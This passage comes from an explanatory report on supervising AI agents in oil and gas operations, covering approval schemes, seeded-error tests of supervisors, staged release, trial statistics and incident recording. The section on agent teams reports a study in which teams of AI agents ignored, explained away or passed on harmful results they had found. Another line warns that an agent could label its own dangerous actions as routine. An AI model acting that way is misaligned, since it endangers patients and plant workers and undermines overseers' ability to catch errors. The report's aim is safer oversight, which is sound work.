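*Managing the unexpected* (2025) put four groups of 23 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant and gave one group AI decision support. Such studies offer ways to measure awareness, but there is no well-established figure for how often drillers or reservoir engineers catch an AI agent's errors.

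### Where automation has helped

People's limits are also a reason to automate. Automated systems can detect failures faster than operators, according to research reviewed in *Human Factors and Design Principles for Safe Remote Operations* (Saghafian, Sætren and colleagues, 2025). One system the paper describes notifies the operator as the operation approaches a limit, leaving time to intervene by hand. It acts by itself only after the operation has passed the limit by more than a safe margin. In another project, described by JPT, developers put drillers through stress tests before deciding which parts of kick detection and preparation for closing the well to automate.

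Involving users late can be expensive. Saghafian and colleagues mention an oil and gas platform that its operator had to evacuate and shut for several months after a design process that didn't involve users enough from the start.

Johnsen and Park regard aviation as the best model. It has built human factors into its work since the Second World War, and the airlines in the industry body IATA, which handle 82 percent of air traffic, lost no aircraft in 2012 or 2017. Automation doesn't fully explain this record, because aviation also has demanding training and a culture of open incident reporting. The Norwegian review mentioned earlier also found that introducing systems gradually, together with users, gave better results.

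This is reasonable evidence that careful automation can make work safer, but it comes from cases and experience rather than controlled comparisons. Saghafian and colleagues analysed only nine petroleum papers and found little empirical evidence on specific design measures, so an approver can't yet say how much a year of user involvement reduces risk.

### How many rigs one engineer can supervise

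An illustrative calculation shows how quickly supervision time shrinks. An engineer watches 4 rigs, and an agent makes 5 recommendations an hour for each.

60 minutes ÷ (4 × 5) = 3 minutes per decision

With 10 rigs, there are 50 recommendations an hour:

60 minutes ÷ (10 × 5) = 1.2 minutes, or 72 seconds

Both figures are calculated as if the engineer does nothing else and the recommendations arrive evenly. Going from 4 rigs to 10 is a 2.5-fold increase, the midpoint of the two- to threefold increase claimed for engineers using ADNOC's operations centre.

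Averages also don't show how often two rigs need help at once. Suppose each rig has a serious problem once every ten hours, each problem takes ten minutes, and the problems are unrelated. When one rig has a problem, the chance that another already has one is about 5 percent with 4 rigs and 14 percent with 10. In JPT's *Societies Tackle Human Challenges of Automation*, Halliburton's Shashi Talya warns that a remote centre will overload its staff if it shows them the same information a driller sees, but for several rigs.

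The best reply is that better filtering can reduce the work per rig. If software passes on only 40 percent of the 50 recommendations that 10 rigs produce each hour, the engineer has 20 to review and again has three minutes for each. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that two general AI systems that differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy needed people to review 39.2 and 29.6 percent of their work to reach the same reliability. At those rates, the engineer would review about 20 or 15 of the 50 recommendations, with about three or four minutes for each.

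The claim of two to three times as many rigs could therefore be true without any loss of attention. To check it, an approver needs to know what the filter discards. If engineers examine 300 randomly chosen discarded items and find nothing serious, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 are serious. But a filter that discards 30 items an hour, or 720 a day, could still discard up to seven serious ones daily. The items it keeps may also be harder than average and take more than three minutes each.

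*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that research disagrees on whether time pressure increases automation bias, so less time per decision won't necessarily cause more mistakes. The company has to measure how many mistakes its own engineers make at each workload.

### Three ways to arrange approval

With approval before each action, the agent acts only after a person agrees. With approval by exception, the agent acts freely within agreed limits and asks for permission to do anything else. With a stop control, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can halt it.

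| | Approval before each action | Approval by exception | Supervision with a stop control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main weakness | People start approving out of habit | A harmful action inside the limits gets no review | The person has to notice in time, and stopping may itself be unsafe |
| Simulation | Replacing the approved model, or passing results to another team | Edits to the rock beyond an agreed range | Large batches of runs on copies of the model |
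| Drilling | Mud weights, casing depths and other changes to the plan | Small changes to drilling parameters within the safe envelope | Only with a tested safe mode and enough time to react |
| Production | The first months on a new well, or wells that share a fragile compressor | Routine set-point changes | Slow processes with a tested fallback |

Simulation needs the fewest approvals, because a bad run on a copy wastes only computing time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. They suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes together. In a reservoir study, an engineer could then review the finished deck once, carefully, instead of answering 40 requests to edit a file.

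Drilling needs a mixture of oversight methods. An engineer should approve a change of mud weight in advance during planning, when the decision can wait. Small adjustments to rotation speed are better suited to approval by exception once the agent has passed its tests. A stop control alone is poor protection because a well keeps changing after the machines stop, which is why Safe Mode Management exists.

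Approval by exception mostly suits production, because conditions change slowly and the control system can enforce the limits. Fixed code should determine which actions count as exceptions, because an agent that classified its own actions could treat a dangerous one as routine, and nobody would see it.

For the most serious approvals, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before they see the agent's. In the earlier example of a plan copied from the wrong well, the draft gave a pore pressure of 4,950 psi. An engineer who had written down 5,100 psi from the approved forecast would see the conflict immediately. Recording a view first takes too long for someone making 20 decisions an hour, but a company could do it for every mud weight and casing depth.

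Mitchell and colleagues also want the approver to be independent of anyone who benefits from approval. On a rig whose contract rewards speed, someone outside the drilling contractor's bonus scheme should approve changes to the safety limits. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, but an approve button doesn't show that the person using it has the time or independence to refuse.

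### Testing supervisors with seeded errors

A company can test oversight by planting known errors among an agent's correct outputs and recording how people respond. Vital Record's *On alert* describes a similar study in a drilling simulator, where some scenarios contained a kick or a loss of drilling mud and others had no fault.

The seeded errors should resemble the agent's likely mistakes, such as a pore pressure taken from a neighbouring well, an injector listed as closed when it is running, or a reading that is two hours old. Most should pass the automatic checks, since errors of that kind were the hardest to catch in the programming study. For drilling and production control, the test should be run in a simulator, because false advice could distract a crew from a real well. Reviewers of plans and reservoir models can be tested during their ordinary work, provided that someone removes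 each error before the file goes any further.

The tester measures three things:

- **Detection:** the share of seeded errors that the supervisor rejects or stops.
- **Time to respond:** the time from when the evidence appears on the screen to an action that would prevent the harm.
- **Wrongful overrides:** the share of correct outputs that the supervisor rejects.

Suppose engineers review 200 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, at the pace of the 4-rig job, and then a similar set at the pace of the 10-rig job. The results are invented.

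| | 3 minutes each | 72 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 9 of 180 | 18 of 180 |

At the faster pace, the engineers miss more errors and reject more good advice. But even if pace made no difference, a gap in detection this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The company would need more seeded errors, spread over several engineers, before setting a limit on the number of rigs.

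The test also shows why an override rate is hard to interpret by itself. An engineer who gets 20 recommendations an hour sees 3,200 in 20 eight-hour shifts. If 1 in 200 is wrong, the engineer sees 16 errors. At the slower pace in the table, the engineer would catch about 13 of them and wrongly reject about 159 correct recommendations. The logged override rate would be about 5 percent, which looks like healthy scepticism, although more than nine in ten of the overrides would be mistakes.

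The slowest response times matter more than the average. In the earlier kick example, the crew had seven minutes to respond. If one crew in ten takes nine minutes, that crew loses the well, even if the average response time is four minutes.

Errors are also much more common in the test (1 in 10) than in daily work (1 in 200), and people who expect errors look harder for them. After the test, a company should therefore plant a few errors over several weeks. The eye-tracking study found differences on a real rig, so the simulator has limits, and crews should also practise the handover during ordinary drills on board.

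Some sessions should test whether people can manage without the agent. The tester disconnects it and asks the engineer to choose a mud weight, or the operator to steady the separator, using only ordinary tools. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI to preserve these skills. Repeating the same exercise every few months would reveal a decline before the skills are needed in an emergency.

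They also warn that monitoring people in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less useful once people try to improve their score on it. A driller who fears a bad score may reject anything doubtful, which raises both detection and wrongful overrides. The company should agree on the tests with the safety representatives, keep the results out of pay and promotion decisions, and respond to missed errors by changing the screen, the workload or the training.

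### When agents work in teams

Some companies hope to ease the burden on people by having agents check each other. But Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that a team of agents can be less careful than a single agent running the same model.

In one of their tasks, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Nobody could meet both goals with the data supplied, so the agents had to choose a compromise. The researchers compared one agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the program into eight parts, one for each coder. They ran each setup about 30 times per model.

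With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs detected sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A good safety result from one agent, or from a team on another task, is therefore weak evidence of how a new team will behave.

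Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to test the whole program, and when they found a harmful result, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours statistically explained about 84 percent of the difference.

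That figure is less certain than it looks. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours from the transcripts and had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Reviews by other agents didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to focus on safety. A group chat helped only sometimes. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the whole program and able to change any part of it.

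The finding probably applies best to teams of language-model agents that divide up a reservoir study or a well plan. If one agent edits the rock properties, another runs the simulator and a third writes the summary, each can do its job properly while none checks whether the final forecast stays within the pressure limit. The finding applies much less to reinforcement-learning controllers, which don't divide tasks by written instructions. The study covered only Claude models on software and consulting work, so a company should give the same petroleum task to its own team of agents and to a single agent, then compare the results.

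The remedy also needs adapting, because an agent that can change any file has much wider permissions than an approver should normally grant. A company could instead let the safety lead block a result and send it back, but Srinivasan and colleagues did not test that version. The safety lead may also miss the same problems as the other agents if it runs on the same model, so it doesn't replace fixed checks or a person.

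Human reviewers can also leave the work to each other. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system in which two people both had formal oversight duties. If three engineers sign off on an agent's well plan, the company should name the one who has to check the draft against the approved pressure forecast.

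## Releasing a system in stages and monitoring it afterwards

An agent and its supervisors can do well in tests and still struggle on a live well, where data arrive late, sensors age and people have other work to do. A company can limit the damage by giving the agent authority in stages and withdrawing that authority when something goes wrong.

### From shadow mode to closed-loop use

The table shows the stages for a hypothetical agent that sets the lift gas rate on 20 wells. The pass marks are illustrative, and a company should write down its own before the first stage begins.

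| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to move on | Events that send it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Calculates settings from live data, but nobody acts on them | 300 recommendations, 15 from each well, over three months that include a shutdown and restart; engineers find none harmful | A harmful recommendation returns it to offline tests |
| Advice | Shows recommendations to engineers, who change the settings themselves | Wells chosen at random to follow the advice do at least as well as the others; engineers catch enough seeded errors | Engineers accept a harmful recommendation, or reject most of the advice |
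| Supervised action | Sends a setting to the well after an engineer approves it | Every command matches the approved one; the fallback works on each well when testers disconnect the agent | An unapproved command or a failed fallback |
| Limited closed-loop use | Changes settings by itself within a narrow range, at first on two wells | A new decision for each added group of wells or wider range | A breached limit, an undetected sensor fault or an untested change to the agent |

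Shadow mode shows engineers whether the agent can handle live data but, like replayed drilling data, doesn't reveal what the agent's own settings would have achieved. The advice stage tests those settings and how people respond to the recommendations. Supervised action tests the link to the equipment. If two systems use different units, a setting of 1.8 million cubic feet a day could reach the controller as 1.8 thousand, even though the engineer saw and approved the right number.

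Lowering the agent's authority should be easier than raising it. Any operator on shift should be able to restrict it to giving advice immediately, while giving it more authority should require a written decision by a named person who has seen the evidence.

Using a system at more sites doesn't replace that decision. Havtil asked Equinor how far it had progressed in qualifying Novos, a drilling system the company had put on several rigs. According to Offshore, Equinor replied that Novos was still at the level "ready for first use" and that its qualification had not changed since the original audit. More facilities had begun using it in the meantime. In December 2025, Havtil issued an order about Novos and gave Equinor until 1 June 2026 to comply.

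### What a trial can prove

Suppose an agent completes *n* independent trials without an error. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of that happening is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95 percent upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 20 clean runs, the shortcut gives 15 percent and the exact formula gives 13.9 percent. An agent that is wrong about one time in seven would therefore complete 20 runs without an error 5 percent of the time.

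| Clean trials | Error rate the trial can't rule out | Time needed with 20 wells and one recommendation per well per day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1 day |
| 59 | 5% | 3 days |
| 300 | 1% | 15 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | About 4 years |

One error in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. To bring it below 1 percent, the team would need 473 trials in total with no second error. If the team fixes the fault instead, it has a new version and must start counting again. It also needs new cases, because it designed the fix around the old ones.

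A supplier can also get a clean result by trying many versions. Suppose ten versions each have an error rate of 14 percent. Each has a 5 percent chance of passing a 20-run test, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a way to avoid this. A company uses one set of cases to choose a rule for which outputs a person reviews. It then freezes the rule and tests the agent and reviewers together on cases it has not used before. They tried the method on 750 clinical audits, and their statistics assume that the cases are independent, which is much harder to defend in an oilfield.

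### Why oilfield trials are seldom independent

An agent that checks a well once a minute makes about 30,000 decisions in 21 days. If the well is steady throughout, nearly all those decisions use the same information, and the company has mainly learned that the agent can handle one steady well.

Wells can also share a reservoir, a compressor, a type of sensor or a badly labelled database. If the agent misreads one well's records because of the labels, it will probably misread the others too. Running the same request 20 times tests how much a language model's answers vary, but on only one problem.

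Statisticians make a rough correction for trials that come in groups:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here *m* is the number of trials per well, and *r* measures how alike the results from one well are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (they all succeed or fail together). The invented gas-lift agent made 300 recommendations, 15 for each well. If *r* is 0.3, these are equivalent to about 58 independent trials, and the upper limit is 5 percent instead of 1 percent. If *r* is 1, they are equivalent to only 20, and the limit is 14 percent. A 5 percent limit may be good enough for the advice stage, where an engineer still makes each decision, but neither limit would justify closed-loop use by itself.

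The company cannot estimate *r* from a trial without errors, so a cautious reviewer counts wells instead of recommendations. The trial also has to cover the conditions the agent will meet later. An onshore trial in summer provides little evidence about how the agent will perform in winter, when hydrates form more easily.

### Rare accidents need other evidence

Even independent trials take too long to cover rare accidents. Suppose crews encounter one kick in every 20 wells. To show that an agent misses fewer than 1 kick in 100, a company would need about 300 kicks without a miss, which means drilling about 6,000 wells. Testers can run 300 varied kicks in a simulator, but the result applies only to kicks like the simulated ones.

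Injecting faults, as in the drilling simulator tests, helps for the same reason. If a sensor sticks once a year on average, there is a 78 percent chance that it won't stick during a three-month trial. Testers who inject that fault can see the agent's response the same day.

With barriers in place, a company needs less evidence about the agent itself. Suppose 300 clean trials show that the agent makes a dangerous error in fewer than 1 in 100 demands, and another 300 show that an automatic trip fails in fewer than 1 in 100. If the two fail independently, both should fail together in fewer than about 1 in 10,000 demands. Showing this by testing the combined system would take about 30,000 clean trials instead of 600. The company still has to check for common-cause failures, which would make the two failures dependent.

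Markussen and colleagues warn that software can pass every test and run for years without trouble and still be unsafe, because it may later receive a new combination of inputs. The standards that Havtil refers to also limit what a company may claim. If a control function was built without a recognised safety standard, the company must assume that it will have a dangerous undetected fault more often than once in ten years. The company may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from a barrier that depends on a person. With an ordinary control agent and an operator, it therefore can't claim better than one dangerous event in 100 years, however well the trials went. That is far too often for an event that could kill people, so in that case the company needs an independent automatic barrier.

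In Digi.no's *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* (2026), Christian Agrell, who directs DNV's AI research programme, calls for systems that detect AI errors and limit their consequences. He argues that the industry can't wait for AI to become error-free.

### Monitoring a maintenance system

The DNV report by Markussen and colleagues gives an example of AI-driven maintenance on offshore drilling platforms. Sensors measure the vibration, temperature and pressure of critical equipment. A model trained on past failures, anomalies and maintenance reports predicts which parts will fail and suggests when to service them. DNV expects fewer accidents and less downtime, but warns that false alarms and missed failures matter most if the system also sets the maintenance intervals.

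Companies already use such systems on a large scale. Equinor, for example, monitors more than 700 rotating machines with around 24,000 sensors, according to OE Digital's *Equinor’s AI Drive Yields $130M in Savings as Digitalization Advances* (2026).

DNV's example has no monitoring plan, but CISA outlines one for a similar system that can only read plant data. In this plan, the company logs every input and output with a timestamp and shows the system's performance on the operators' existing screens where possible. It uses statistical process control to distinguish unusual predictions from ordinary variation. CISA also wants owners to compare the numbers of false alarms and real faults.

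Suppose a company has 700 machines, 28 of which fail in a year, and the system warns of 24 of those failures. It checks each machine once a week, which makes 36,400 checks a year in total, and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of them. The company then gets 364 false alarms and 24 correct ones. Engineers find a real fault behind only about one alarm in 16, so they may well stop investigating the alarms.

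The system averages about 7.5 alarms a week. A week with 16 or more would very rarely happen by chance, so engineers should then check whether a sensor, process or model has changed. They should also investigate a week without any alarms, because a broken data connection is more likely than all 700 machines being healthy.

Counting alarms doesn't reveal missed failures, however. If the system deteriorated and warned of only 14 of the 28 failures, the average number of alarms a week would fall from 7.5 to 7.3, which nobody would notice. Engineers have to check the saved predictions for a warning after every breakdown. With about seven failures a quarter, they would expect one miss from the healthy system and three or four from the deteriorated one, so it could take six months to be reasonably sure of the difference.

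Inspections test the system faster than waiting for failures. When engineers replace a bearing because of a warning, they prevent the failure that would have confirmed it, so they should examine the old bearing for damage. They should also open a random sample of machines that had no warning, to look for faults the system missed. Routine maintenance gives them more chances to find such faults, so the company should keep its old maintenance intervals after the system goes live until the inspection results support longer ones.

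The usual response to drift is to retrain the model on recent data. Markussen and colleagues also mention models that adjust themselves continuously, but these are hard to approve because the version in use may differ from the one that passed its tests. CISA recommends validating changes in a simulated environment before they reach the plant, and an approver can require this for every retrained version.

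In *Kunstig Intelligens (KI)*, a presentation at a Havtil seminar on maintenance, Lootz (2026) listed questions the regulator has about systems that detect equipment failure early. The questions include whether the data represent the equipment's real condition, whether the system logs its errors and how the company will maintain it. She described companies' plans for maintaining their models as somewhat unclear.

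### Changes after release

Changes can also come from outside the model. Lootz and colleagues found that it was sometimes unclear whether the supplier or the buyer would maintain a system. The contract should specify who is responsible and require notice of every update, and the buyer should name one person who decides what to test.

| Change | What could go wrong | Tests to repeat | How to roll back |
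|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the underlying model | The agent interprets requests or chooses tools differently | All acceptance and fault tests, then shadow mode beside the old version | Restore the old model, prompt and settings together |
| Someone edits a prompt | An instruction to "keep answers short" makes the agent leave out units and dates | All acceptance tests, because an edit can affect unrelated answers | Restore the saved prompt |
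| Someone moves a sensor | A healthy well appears to have changed | Calibration, limits, alarms and any fault test that uses the sensor | Return to advice or shadow mode until engineers have corrected the readings |
| The field matures | Conditions move outside the range the company tested | Recent cases from the same field, including its newest faults | Narrow the agent's limits or return to advice, because no older version will fit better |

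A small physical change can look like a serious fault. If engineers replace a deep pressure gauge with one 100 metres higher in a column of oil with a density of 800 kilograms per cubic metre, the new gauge reads about 7.8 bar lower. An agent without a record of the move could interpret the drop as falling reservoir pressure.

The changes that occur as a field matures are the easiest to overlook because nobody files a change request for them. The company can set a trigger in advance, such as a water cut above the highest value tested.

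Engineers usually check a software update by rerunning the old tests and looking for the same results, but Markussen and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for agents when their output varies between runs. The team can compare pass rates instead. Suppose the old version passes 190 of 200 cases and the new one passes 180. The totals alone are weak evidence of a decline. If the new version fixed four of the old failures but introduced 14 others, the evidence is stronger, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time. The team should also run the old version twice to see how many results change without any update, and read the 14 new failures, since one dangerous failure can be reason enough to reject the update.

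The log should record with each output a release number that identifies the model version and its settings, the prompts, tools, permissions, document index, fixed checks, sensor configuration and control limits. Engineers can then restore a whole combination they have tested, instead of creating another untested one by, for example, running an old prompt with a new model.

Suppliers sometimes withdraw old models, so the contract should require the supplier to keep the previous model available until the new one has proved reliable. If the supplier can't promise this, the only dependable rollback is to work without the agent. The team should practise and time the rollback before release.

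Restoring the old version doesn't reverse decisions that people have already made. If a faulty release ran for three weeks, engineers need the log to find every recommendation that someone acted on. They can't move a well that has already been drilled, but they can still carry out an inspection that was skipped.

### Why no reported incidents doesn't mean no incidents

Havtil stated in 2025 that companies had reported no AI incidents to it and that it had not investigated any. It also said that nobody had developed criteria for reporting such incidents and that it had seen no systematic reporting inside companies. Lootz and colleagues add that they knew of no investigation of an AI incident in the industry worldwide.

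Havtil's 2026 material mentions AI and incidents but announces no criteria. Lootz's February presentation lists a need for more sharing and learning across the industry. Havtil's *Can artificial intelligence help improve learning from incidents* describes a workshop on using AI to analyse incident reports, which ended without specific plans for further work. Havtil may have announced a change elsewhere, so a company operating in Norway should ask it what it currently expects.

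The EU AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Many petroleum agents fall outside that class, though, and Norway was behind schedule in adopting the Act in August 2026, according to *The EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm BAHR.

The absence of reports is weak evidence that AI has caused no harm. Without reporting criteria, a driller who receives bad advice and ignores it has no reason to report anything. If an accident happens, investigators classify it by its physical effects. The 2025 investigations listed in Havtil's *Årsrapport 2025* include a well control incident, a discharge and lifting accidents. The list doesn't connect any of them with AI, but a label such as "well control" wouldn't show whether software had contributed. In its letter to companies, Havtil acknowledged that little is known about how AI might be one of several underlying causes.

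Incidents involving AI could easily go uncounted. Suppose, for illustration, that AI contributed to ten incidents, and there was a 5 percent chance each time that someone recognised its role and reported it. The chance of no reports would be about 60 percent. The 3/n rule doesn't help here, because nobody knows how many decisions AI has influenced or how many of its errors people noticed.

### What to put in an incident record

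Companies have good reason to record events that harmed nobody. Lootz and colleagues credit the study of incidents and near misses with much of the safety improvement on the Norwegian shelf since the 1990s. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that could have caused harm as incidents.

The record below uses the earlier example of an agent that copied a mud weight from the wrong well. The details are invented.

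| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened and when | On 14 March, the planning agent proposed 9.7-pound mud for a well that needed 10.0 |
| Type of event | Near miss; other options are harm, human override, failed fallback and loss of accuracy |
| Level of authority | Advisory |
| Version | Release 4.2 |
| Data and steps | A report from a neighbouring well; log of searches and tool calls attached |
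| How people responded | An engineer compared the draft with the approved pressure forecast two days later and rejected it |
| Was the override right? | Yes, a second engineer confirmed it |
| Barriers | The engineer's review worked; someone had switched off the automatic pressure check |
| Actual and worst credible harm | None; a kick |
| Contributing causes | Similar well names, and no well name on the summary screen |
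| Exposure | Release 4.2 had drafted 140 mud weights |
| Follow-up | Check the other 139, restore the automatic check and add this case to the acceptance tests |

The system should log every override automatically, with no form to fill in first. Someone can complete the full record later if the override prevented harm or turned out to be a mistake. Mistaken overrides belong in the records because they can reveal a confusing screen or a loss of trust in good advice.

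The exposure field lets the company calculate an error rate. One known error in 140 drafts is about 0.7 percent, but the true rate could be higher because engineers have not yet checked all of the other 139.

Sharing these records would help companies that have too few incidents of their own to find a pattern. Participants at Havtil's workshop wanted a common set of cause categories that companies could match to their own categories. They also said that many companies are reluctant to share details for legal, competitive and security reasons. Removing the names of wells and companies would ease some of those concerns, but the shared record should keep the supplier's name and model version so that others using the same system can check their own installations.
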